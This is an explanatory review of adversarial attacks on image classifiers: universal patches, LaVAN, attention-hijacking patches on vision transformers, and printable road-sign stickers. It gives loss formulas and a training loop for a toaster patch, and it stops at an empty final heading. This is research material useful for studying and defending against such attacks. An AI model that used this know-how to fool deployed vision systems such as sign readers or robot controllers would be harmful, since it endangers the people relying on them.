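# Adversarial patches and feature squeezing in image classification

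## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker may change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. One way to make such an input is with an adversarial patch, where the attacker sets the pixels freely in a confined region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) described patches that work on many different images. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed the defence of the same name, which lowers the precision of an image, for instance by rounding its colours. The aim is either to weaken the attacker's changes or to detect them by comparing the classifier's answers before and after squeezing.

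Adversarial patches and feature squeezing both grew out of a puzzling result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy and colleagues took an ordinary image and searched for the closest image that a network would give a chosen wrong label. With photographs, the two images were often so similar that people could not tell them apart. The best-known case is a picture of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a change people would not notice.

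### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a grey image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most of the experiments use three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a network common in the ImageNet experiments, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its input is a list of 268,203 numbers.

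The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. What comes out at the end is one score per class, called a logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₘ))

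Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and toaster, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier reports "cat", the most probable class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A class whose logit is k higher than another's is e^k times as probable.

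### Following the gradient

Training uses a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a toaster. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which is the set of slopes describing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Training then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

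An attacker also uses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The slope shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. Changing the pixels in those directions lowers the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses linear models to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker shifts each of n values by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though each still shifts by only ε. With an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step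 in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score rises by less than 0.0002 for four values and by about 10.5 for the 268,203 values of an Inception input. The second figure is far larger than the logit gaps in the example above. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to explain adversarial examples. Their main evidence was that an attack built on this assumption worked. Later work has also proposed other explanations, and researchers kept using the attack after the dispute faded.

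### Measuring the size of a change

The literature mostly uses three measures of how small a change to an image is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes them for pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

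A grey image of four pixels is enough to show how they come apart. Let the original be (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8).

| Altered image | Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | every pixel by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | last pixel by 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0) | last pixel by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the top row, the L2 distance is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, the same as for the single change of 0.2 in the row below. A faint change spread over the image can therefore have the same L2 distance as a stronger change in one place. L0 does not depend on the size of a change, so it is 1 whether the last pixel changes by 0.2 or goes completely black.

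Distances reported in different papers are not always directly comparable. Some papers use the 0-to-255 scale, on which an L∞ limit of 16 equals about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale used here. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed once if any of its three values differ, while some other L0 attacks count each value separately, which can triple the figure. Carlini and Wagner conceded that none of the three distances tracks human perception well, and they used them largely because earlier work had.

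A perturbation budget is a limit on how much the attacker may change. When the limit is a distance, it is usually written as ε.

### The attacks that later experiments use

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss J for the correct label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

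On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. A shift of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white.

FGSM takes one large step, which is imprecise because the gradient changes along the way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes the basic iterative method (BIM), also known as I-FGSM, which takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original. For ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the paper's rule gives ten steps of size 1. Against Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet images, FGSM roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest ε, then reduced it little further until ε became large. For ε below 48, the iterative method reduced accuracy more than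 FGSM while changing the image less.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget. The projection is the clipping step, generalised to any set of permitted changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is about the networks they tried, and it assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

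Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and do as much harm as it allows. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change δ that achieves a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small (the L2 version squares the change's L2 norm), and a binary search picks the constant c that balances the two terms. The second term, f, is computed from the logits. For the cat picture above with "toaster" as the target, f starts at 2 − 0 = 2 and reaches zero when toaster's logit equals the highest of the others. The confidence margin κ sets how far below zero f can fall. At κ = 0, f stops falling at that point. At κ = 5, it keeps falling until toaster's logit leads by 5, which makes toaster about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. A larger κ requires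 a larger change to the image, but the resulting adversarial example is more likely to fool other networks too.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a version for each distance. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least, until only a small set can still change. Every version must produce a valid image, so Carlini and Wagner rounded each pixel value to one of the 256 permitted levels. Where rounding made the attack fail, they searched further to restore it.

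Carlini and Wagner used logits to get around a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They found that distillation made the network so confident that the computer rounded the gradients used by some of those attacks to zero. The distilled network still had adversarial examples, and the new attack found one every time.

### What the attacker wants and knows

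A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier reports one particular wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, even one very similar to the correct class. ImageNet contains several breeds of sled dog, and Kurakin and colleagues thought it uninteresting to turn one into another, so they also aimed for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) says that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, because each is then tested on the harder task. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

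Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the model or guess from similar models. Transfer makes this difference less important, because an image computed to fool one network often fools another. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model, compute adversarial images against it, and use them on the target.

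Attackers also differ in whether they take account of the defence. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) called an attacker static if they use existing methods unaware of any defence, and adaptive if they know the defence and tailor the attack to it. In their main tests of squeezing, Xu and colleagues assumed a static white-box attacker, who has full access to the trained network but does not know that its inputs are being squeezed.

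Static tests overstate a defence's robustness, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. These evaluations were weaker evidence than they seemed. Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, even though the designers had tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks. The value of an adaptive evaluation depends on how well the attack fits the defence, and a paper may call its attack adaptive even when the fit is poor.

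### Two kinds of budget

The attacks above mostly work within a limit on distance. Under an L∞ budget the attacker may touch every pixel, but none by more than ε. The patch attacker has a budget of another kind, fixed by area. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote it with a mask m, a list holding 1 for each pixel inside the region and 0 for each pixel outside:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

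The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so δ replaces the original image inside the region and leaves the rest unchanged. With the mask (0, 0, 0, 1), an attacker on the four-pixel image could set the last pixel to any value from 0 to 1 but could not change the others. Karmon and colleagues used a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area. Changing every colour value in that square from one end of the scale to the other would give an L2 distance of about 73, compared with about 2 for shifting every value in the whole image by 1/255.

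Even conventional attacks can change an image in very different ways, as Xu and colleagues' measurements on 100 ImageNet photographs show. BIM altered 98% of the pixels by at most about 0.004 (1/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. The L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, aimed at a neighbouring class in the list, altered only 0.3% of the pixels, or about 150, but by as much as 0.9. Both attacks fooled the network every time. A patch also changes a few pixels by a large amount, but those pixels must be next to each other, whereas the L0 attack can change pixels anywhere in the image.

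The right budget to study depends on the threat. Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be hard to see because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who did notice a patch might mistake it for art. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticized the whole literature on small perturbations, finding little connection between its rules and any actual security problem. In one of their examples, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, and viewers will accept cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight.

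Limiting changes to a small distance from the original image is meant to make the problem precise enough to check. Mądry and colleagues valued an explicit set of permitted changes because a defence can then have a definite guarantee that covers all of them. Even with this restriction, the problem remains largely unsolved according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning that calls robustness to such bounded changes a "toy" problem.

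Xu et al. designed feature squeezing with distance budgets in mind. According to He et al., of its two main operations, reducing the colour depth removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. A patch makes large changes to many neighbouring pixels, and its budget doesn't limit how much each pixel may change. Neither budget alone is enough to determine whether an operation designed to remove faint or scattered changes has any effect on a solid block of strong ones.

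## How an adversarial patch is computed

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each search for a change that works on one particular image. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that an attacker could make in advance, without knowing which image it would appear in. They chose a target class, "toaster" in their best-known example, and computed a single block of pixels that makes a classifier label pictures of many different things as "toaster". They still followed the gradient, but optimized the patch to work on many images and in many positions.

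### The patch operator and the objective

Brown and colleagues described the pasting step with a function A(p, x, l, t), the patch application operator. Its inputs are the patch p, the image x, a location l, and a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale. The operator first applies t to the patch and then overwrites the image with the result at location l. A mask allows the patch to have any shape, for example a circle. The patch they looked for is

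p̂ = the p that maximises E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over images, locations and transformations, all drawn at random.

The logarithm affects which patch scores best. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 in three placements and 0.001 in a fourth, while another gives it 0.6 in all four. The first patch has a higher average probability (0.68 against 0.60) but a much lower average log-probability (−1.81 against −0.51), because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero. The objective therefore favours the second patch, which succeeds in all four placements.

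Averaging over random changes is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) because ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight rotation or rescaling. They chose a range of transformations beforehand and optimised the image for its average success over that range. The average cannot be computed exactly, so at each step they estimated its gradient from a random sample of the transformations.

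Athalye and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, choosing a wrong class at random for each. They then applied 1,000 new random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise to each finished image. On average, the network reported the chosen class 96.4% of the time. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. For example, fooling the network under rotations of up to 30° requires a smaller change than fooling it under rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

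Athalye and colleagues also penalised visible differences from the original picture. Brown and colleagues left that penalty out. They also averaged over different images, which makes the patch universal.

### One training iteration

A single iteration for a toaster patch looks roughly like this:

```
draw an image x from the training set
draw a location l and a transformation t
x' = A(p, x, l, t)                    (paste the patch)
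loss = -log Pr(toaster | x')          (run the classifier)
g = gradient of loss with respect to the pixels of p
p = p - step_size * g
clip every value of p to the range 0 to 1
```

In practice, an attacker would average the loss over a batch of draws before each update. To train the patch on several networks at once, the attacker adds up their losses.

Computing g requires backpropagating through the pasting step as well as the network. This is easy because rotating or scaling a patch makes each pasted pixel a weighted sum of pixels in p. Backpropagation first computes a slope for every pixel of x′, then carries the slopes inside the pasted region back to p through the same weights. If the operator doubles the patch's width and height by copying pixels, each pixel of p fills four pixels of the image, and its slope is the sum of their four slopes. The attacker ignores the slopes outside the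 pasted region.

The gradient from one draw is noisy. For example, it may shift the patch towards a colour that helps only against a grassy background. Later draws with other backgrounds tend to cancel such changes, while changes that help in nearly all draws accumulate.

### Tests on five networks

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared three ways of making a patch.

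| Condition | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| White-box ensemble | all five networks together | the same five, with results averaged |
| White-box single model | one network | the same network |
| Black-box | four networks | the fifth, left out of training |

As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. For each patch size, they used 400 randomly chosen test images and placed the patch at a random location in each.

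"Adversarial Patch" plots success rates against patch size. Karmon and colleagues read the white-box results as about 90% success once the patch covers about 10% of the image, which is a square with sides of about 95 pixels in a 299 by 299 image. A photograph of a toaster, used as a control, did far worse than the computed patches. Without this control, one could suppose that the networks were simply detecting a toaster that was really in the picture.

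A patch covering ten percent of the image is large compared with some other attacks. Brown and colleagues mention one that fools the network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, 0.1% of the total. That attack computes a new change for each image and succeeds if the network picks any wrong class. The universal patch has to produce one particular class on images the attacker has never seen, wherever it is placed. Brown and colleagues also disguised patches and printed them to photograph.

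### LaVAN and the two-percent patch

Karmon and colleagues wanted to find blind spots in classifiers, not to print patches. They asked how small a visible patch could be if it did not cover the image's main object. Their LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) patch is the 42-by-42 square mentioned earlier, which covers 1,764 of the image's 89,401 pixels, or 1.97%.

Karmon and colleagues pasted the patch in with the mask formula given earlier, but their loss differs from Brown and colleagues' loss. LaVAN works on the logits and maximises

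logit of the target class − logit of the source class

where the source class is the network's answer for the unpatched image. The cat picture used earlier shows the difference. Its probabilities were 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for toaster. The log-probability of "toaster" has a slope of 0.91 with respect to toaster's own logit, −0.67 with respect to cat's and −0.24 with respect to dog's. In LaVAN's objective the slopes are 1, −1 and 0, and they stay there. When toaster's probability reaches 0.99, the slope of its log-probability has shrunk to 0.01, so there is little left to push with. Karmon and colleagues reported that working with logits sped up the optimisation. (Their printed algorithm has a slip: its update step, taken literally, would lower the target's logit. The objective above is the one to follow.)

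Karmon and colleagues also tried two rules for the pixel values. In the "image domain", every value must lie between 0 and 1, as in a real picture. In the "network domain", values may go outside that range, which they likened to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. No image file or photograph could reproduce such values, so only the image-domain results are relevant to an attacker who has to supply an actual picture.

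They first computed each network-domain patch for a single image, target class and location near a corner. A patch counted as successful if the target class reached a probability of 90% within 10,000 iterations. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this experiment: 100 random combinations, then a success rate of 79% over 110 combinations, and later 75 successes out of 100. The success rate can therefore only be placed somewhere between 75% and 80%. Under looser criteria, the network ranked the target class first in 91% of cases and stopped predicting the original class in 98%.

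When one of these patches was shifted by a single pixel in any direction, the network again predicted the original class with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs unless a border of the original photograph was copied with it. Evidently the optimisation had fitted the patch to the exact pixels around it.

Karmon and colleagues used a method similar to Brown and colleagues' to make a patch that would work in different locations. At each iteration, they picked one of 100 training images and a location at random, but they did not rotate or rescale the patch. They stopped when the target class had reached a probability of 90% in 30 consecutive iterations. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

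| Result on new images | Network domain | Image domain |
|---|---|---|
| Target class at 90% or more | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original class no longer first | 100% | 78.9% |

Image-domain patches, which use ordinary pixel values, had a targeted attack success rate of 74.1%, counting every attempt in which the target class ranked first. Only 4.8% of attempts ended in a third class, so when a patch displaced the original answer, the network nearly always chose the target. The corner may have been a hard place to attack from. When Karmon and colleagues moved the network-domain patches across whole images, the target reached 90% confidence at 83% of the locations on average, about twice the rate in the corner.

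Results varied widely between classes. On pictures of bananas, the image-domain baseball patch raised the average probability of "baseball" to 0.98, while the volcano patch reached only 0.06 for "volcano". Almost every patch did poorly on pictures of academic gowns, where even the baseball patch reached only 0.18. Karmon and colleagues guessed that a class with a distinctive local texture, like the stitching on a baseball, fits into a small square more easily than one that depends on overall shape, but 14 targets are too few to confirm this.

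LaVAN's 2% patch and Brown and colleagues' 10% patch therefore solve different problems. The smaller patch had to fool only one network and always appeared upright at the same size. Both methods still work on newer networks when the patch is large enough. Dutta and Zhang (2025) reran them in *IAP* with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the image. Success rates were between 93.6% and 100% on ResNet-50, VGG16 and two sizes of Swin Transformer, a design from 2021.

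### Is the patch more salient than real objects?

Brown and colleagues believed that a patch can override everything else in a picture because it is "much more salient" to the network than any real object, though they did not test this explanation. They reasoned that a photograph may contain several objects but an ImageNet label names only one, so a network trained on such labels has to learn which object stands out most.

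Karmon and colleagues tested whether the patch is the most salient thing in a patched image by "repairing" such images. They changed all the pixels of a misclassified image along the gradient until the network returned the original class, and added up how much each pixel had changed. They also ran a version that pushed the image away from the target class. If the patch were the most salient thing, most of the repair might be expected to happen there. In a picture of a killer whale labelled "baseball", the patch changed a good deal, but so did the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repair barely changed the patch and instead strengthened the front of the car.

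They then repeated this for 2,800 patched images and found the 42-by-42 window with the most repair activity in each. This window rarely overlapped the patch, with overlap rates from 0.13% to 5.4% depending on the measure. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, since 42 of the 258 possible positions in each direction overlap it. For image-domain patches, when the measure was the total activity in the window, the rates were 5.4% and 5.2%, about twice chance. All the other rates were well below chance.

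The repair maps show where a small change to the image would do most to restore the correct answer, and that place can be far from the cause of the error. This is why the maps assign little weight to the patch, even though the patch must have caused the error because nothing else in the image changed.

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how patches affect convolutional networks such as Inception and ResNet. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of feature vectors, each mostly describing one area of the image. The network averages these vectors and computes the logits from the average. A patch strongly affects only the vectors near it, so those few have to be large enough to outweigh the rest.

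Suppose each of the grid's 49 positions contributes one unit of evidence for "whale" over "baseball". If a patch controls 12 of them, the other 37 still contribute 37 units for "whale". To outweigh them, the 12 must average more than three units each for "baseball".

Yu and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in ResNet-50, using LaVAN patches that covered 5% of the image. They divided the largest change the patch made to any feature vector by the average length of the vectors in the clean image. They calculated from the network's geometry that a successful patch should need a ratio above about 2.2, and 99.2% of tested images met this bound. The ratio also grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early block of layers to 3.39 in the last.

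The same arithmetic may explain how a patch can dominate the answer yet hardly appear on a repair map. An average weights every position equally, so one more unit of evidence for "whale" helps just as much on the whale as on the patch, however large the patch's own contribution. If the network is more sensitive to small changes on the whale, the gradient will be larger there. Karmon and colleagues did not examine this possibility, but it fits both sets of measurements.

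### What heat maps show

A different kind of map supports Brown and colleagues. Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining a classifier's answer, draws a heat map from the features of a late layer. The heat for a class at position (i, j) is

heat = max( 0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

where Aₖ(i, j) is the strength of feature k at that position and αₖ is the average slope of the class's logit with respect to that feature. Because the formula multiplies slope by strength, an unusually strong feature produces a lot of heat. The repair maps depend on slopes alone.

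*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) measured the heat on ordinary targeted patches in the top left corner of 50,000 ImageNet images. The patches covered 8.2% of the image but contained 76.26% of the heat for the target class, making them extremely salient by this measure.

Subramanya and colleagues then trained patches to fool the classifier without showing up in a Grad-CAM heat map. They added a second term to the loss, the share of the map's heat that falls on the patch. This share fell to 6.80%, less than the patch would get if the heat were spread evenly. The network still classified 77.88% of the images as the target class, compared with 99.98% for the ordinary patches. An attacker can thus hide a patch from Grad-CAM and keep most of its effect, so the heat map can miss the true cause of an error.

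Dutta and Zhang revisited the question in 2025 with patches designed to be hard for people to notice. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in about 70% of cases, ranging from 53.70% for ResNet-50 to 81.30% for the larger Swin Transformer. They took this as evidence against the salience account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a randomly placed point would fall outside a patch covering 14% of the image 86% of the time. Their patches contained the hottest point in about 30% of cases, roughly twice the 14% expected by chance, but their method deliberately places patches where the heat for the correct class is high, which could account for the excess.

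These results support a limited version of Brown and colleagues' explanation. Optimisation with no other constraint tends to find patches that produce very strong features, and in that sense they are more salient than real objects. But a patch can work without showing up on a heat map, so a defence that relies on hot spots will miss patches trained to evade it.

### What people see in the patches

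Karmon and colleagues noticed that their transferable patches often looked like miniature versions of the target class, with fur, eyes or beaks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people who had not been told the target class could also see the resemblance.

Researchers obtained 22 LaVAN images for which Inception v3 gave the target class a probability above 75%. They told 200 participants, recruited online, that a machine had given surprising answers for these pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. For each picture, participants chose between two labels, the machine's answer and one taken at random from the other pictures. Each label came with five example photographs. For example, a person looking at a subway train with a noisy square in one corner might have to choose between "milk can" and another label.

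The machine's label was chosen more often than chance by 87% of participants and for all 22 images. The 87% is the share of participants who beat chance, not the share of answers that were correct. The task was also much easier than the network's, because participants had two options instead of 1,000 and had photographs to compare. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people would recognise a milk can in the noise without being offered the label.

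The experiment does show that the patches contain something of the target class that people can recognise. Zhou and Firestone proposed a "knowable noise" conjecture, which holds that people will tend to find that adversarial images resemble the target class if the noise is visible, the attack is robust and transferable, and the attacked system recognises ordinary pictures about as well as people do. They distinguished looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier's output can't reflect the difference because it must be a label from a fixed list.

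In Brown and colleagues' test, the toaster photograph was less effective than the computed patch, so a good patch needs more than resemblance to the target class. The optimisation seems to find the features that count most towards that class and exaggerate them far beyond what a real object would show.

### Capturing attention in vision transformers

Many convolutional networks combine evidence from different parts of an image by averaging over a grid. Vision transformers, which became common after 2020, use a mechanism called attention instead, and this gives a patch another way to dominate the classification.

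A typical vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. It adds one more, the class token, whose final value determines the label. In each attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. To update a token, the network compares its query with the keys of all the tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

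new content = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d ) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If all 197 keys match a query equally well, each token gets 0.5% of the attention. If one key scores 8 points higher than the rest, the softmax gives its token 94% of the attention. If that token is under the patch, the attacker controls nearly everything the updated token receives.

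Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that one key can score highly with most queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, and so do the keys, with a gap between the two groups. Moving a single key towards the queries therefore raises its score with almost all of them. Large weights and long token vectors make this easier because they amplify a small change in the token.

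A patch can affect the output of an attention layer by changing the values or by changing the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, because the softmax is nearly flat when one option dominates. Ordinary gradient attacks such as PGD therefore behave almost as if the weights were fixed. Their method, Attention-Fool, adds a loss term that directly rewards high scores between the queries and the patch's key before the softmax is applied.

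The test used a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers exactly one token, in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly. Both attacks used PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. ViT and DeiT are two families of vision transformer.

| Network and input width | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention term |
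|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image almost completely defeated the smaller-input ViT-B. The attention term helped a good deal on the larger-input ViT-B but hardly at all on the larger-input DeiT-B. These results don't show that universal patches can be this small, because Lovisotto and colleagues computed a new patch for every image, kept it in one place and counted any wrong class as a success. They also cautioned that a patch in the centre might have reduced the ResNet's accuracy more.

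Lovisotto and colleagues showed that a patch can stop a detector from finding objects far from the patch. They attacked DETR, a detector that uses attention, with a patch near the top left corner of the image. In one version of DETR, the standard detection score fell from 54.41 to 2.07 out of 100, even though they left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch. They had optimised the patch for this effect, so an ordinary toaster patch might still behave as Brown and colleagues expected, making the detector report a toaster without affecting its other detections.

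*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) extends this to a larger system, BLIP, which writes captions for images. The attack alters seven of the 16-by-16-pixel squares in an image, about 1.2% of the picture. It computes how much each square contributes to the others through attention, selects the squares that most often rank highest across a batch of images, and optimises one perturbation for the whole batch. The perturbation, computed from 20 photographs, produced the caption the attacker wanted in 94–96% of attempts. The seven squares need not touch, so the attack is less constrained than one that uses a single patch.

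*DRIFT* (2026) directly measured how a patch captures attention in a model that controls a robot arm. It measured the attention from the word "bowl", which named the object the robot was supposed to grasp, to different parts of the camera image. The patch area made up 3.5% of the image tokens and received 1.7% of the attention when no patch was there. With the patch in place, it received 28–33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt. These figures come from a single failure and do not prove that the shift in attention caused it.

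*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how transformers give excessive attention to a few tokens with unusually large values even in ordinary images, often in areas with little information such as plain background. High attention alone is therefore not a sign of attack, and it is a poor measure of what a person would call salient. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific sign and reported that tokens under a patch have higher entropy than the others, meaning that their numbers are spread more evenly after a softmax.

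Attacks of this kind also depend on the type of attention. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that they assume every token can attend to every other. In deformable attention, a token attends to only a few sampled points, so attackers have had to use one patch to steer the sampling towards a second patch that carries the harmful pattern. The Swin Transformers in Dutta and Zhang's tests also restrict attention, in their case to small windows of the image. Brown and colleagues' patch has no attention term in its loss, but it succeeded against these models at least 97.9% of the time when it covered 14% of the image.

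## Using a patch in the physical world and against unknown models

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote the patch straight into the image file. To fool a classifier that uses a real camera, an attacker has to print the patch and place it in view, and the printer, the light and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the classifier. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, give these difficulties as the reason researchers have studied physical attacks less than digital ones. An outsider also rarely has the model's parameters, and can't compute its gradient without them.

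### What printing and photography change

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours in an image file. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced a penalty for the others, the non-printability score:

score = Σ (over colours c in the pattern) Π (over printable colours p) |c − p|

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour is printable. Suppose a printer could produce only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9. A pattern value of 0.9 would add nothing to the score, while 0.5 would add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Including the score in the loss moves the optimisation towards colours the printer can reproduce.

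Distance and angle change how much of the pattern the camera records. A patch at twice the distance covers a quarter as many pixels, so its finer details blur together, and a patch seen from the side looks narrower. Very faint changes may not register on the camera's sensor, which is one reason physical attacks use strong, visible patterns.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built several of these effects into the training of stickers for road signs. They minimised

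λ‖m · δ‖ + non-printability score + E[ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m · δ), t) ]

The mask m confines the pattern δ to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the pattern from becoming stronger than it needs to be. The last term is the average loss for the target label t over many images xᵢ of the sign. If an image shows the sign at an angle, Tᵢ turns the pattern to match. This is expectation over transformation, except that Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs of signs taken at various distances and angles and in different light, because they thought that purely synthetic changes could miss physical effects.

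Brown and colleagues' objective for the toaster patch, described earlier, covers much less.

| Change | Toaster patch | Road-sign stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Printer colours | left out | non-printability score |
| Distance and angle | random scaling and rotation | real photographs and synthetic changes |
| Lighting | left out | real photographs and random brightness |
| Blur and camera processing | left out | only as they occur in the photographs |

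How much this training helps depends on the kind of change. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that recognises groceries. They ran digital tests with one kind of change at a time. When they distorted the images, the network classified 30.70% correctly under an ordinary patch and 22.26% under a patch trained with distortion. For rotation, the figures were closer, at 13.01% and 11.98%.

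Digital tests probably overstate how well patches work in the physical world. According to *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), printing errors and camera noise would probably weaken sticker attacks, so a network's accuracy against digital stickers is a lower bound on its accuracy against real ones.

### The toaster sticker and its disguises

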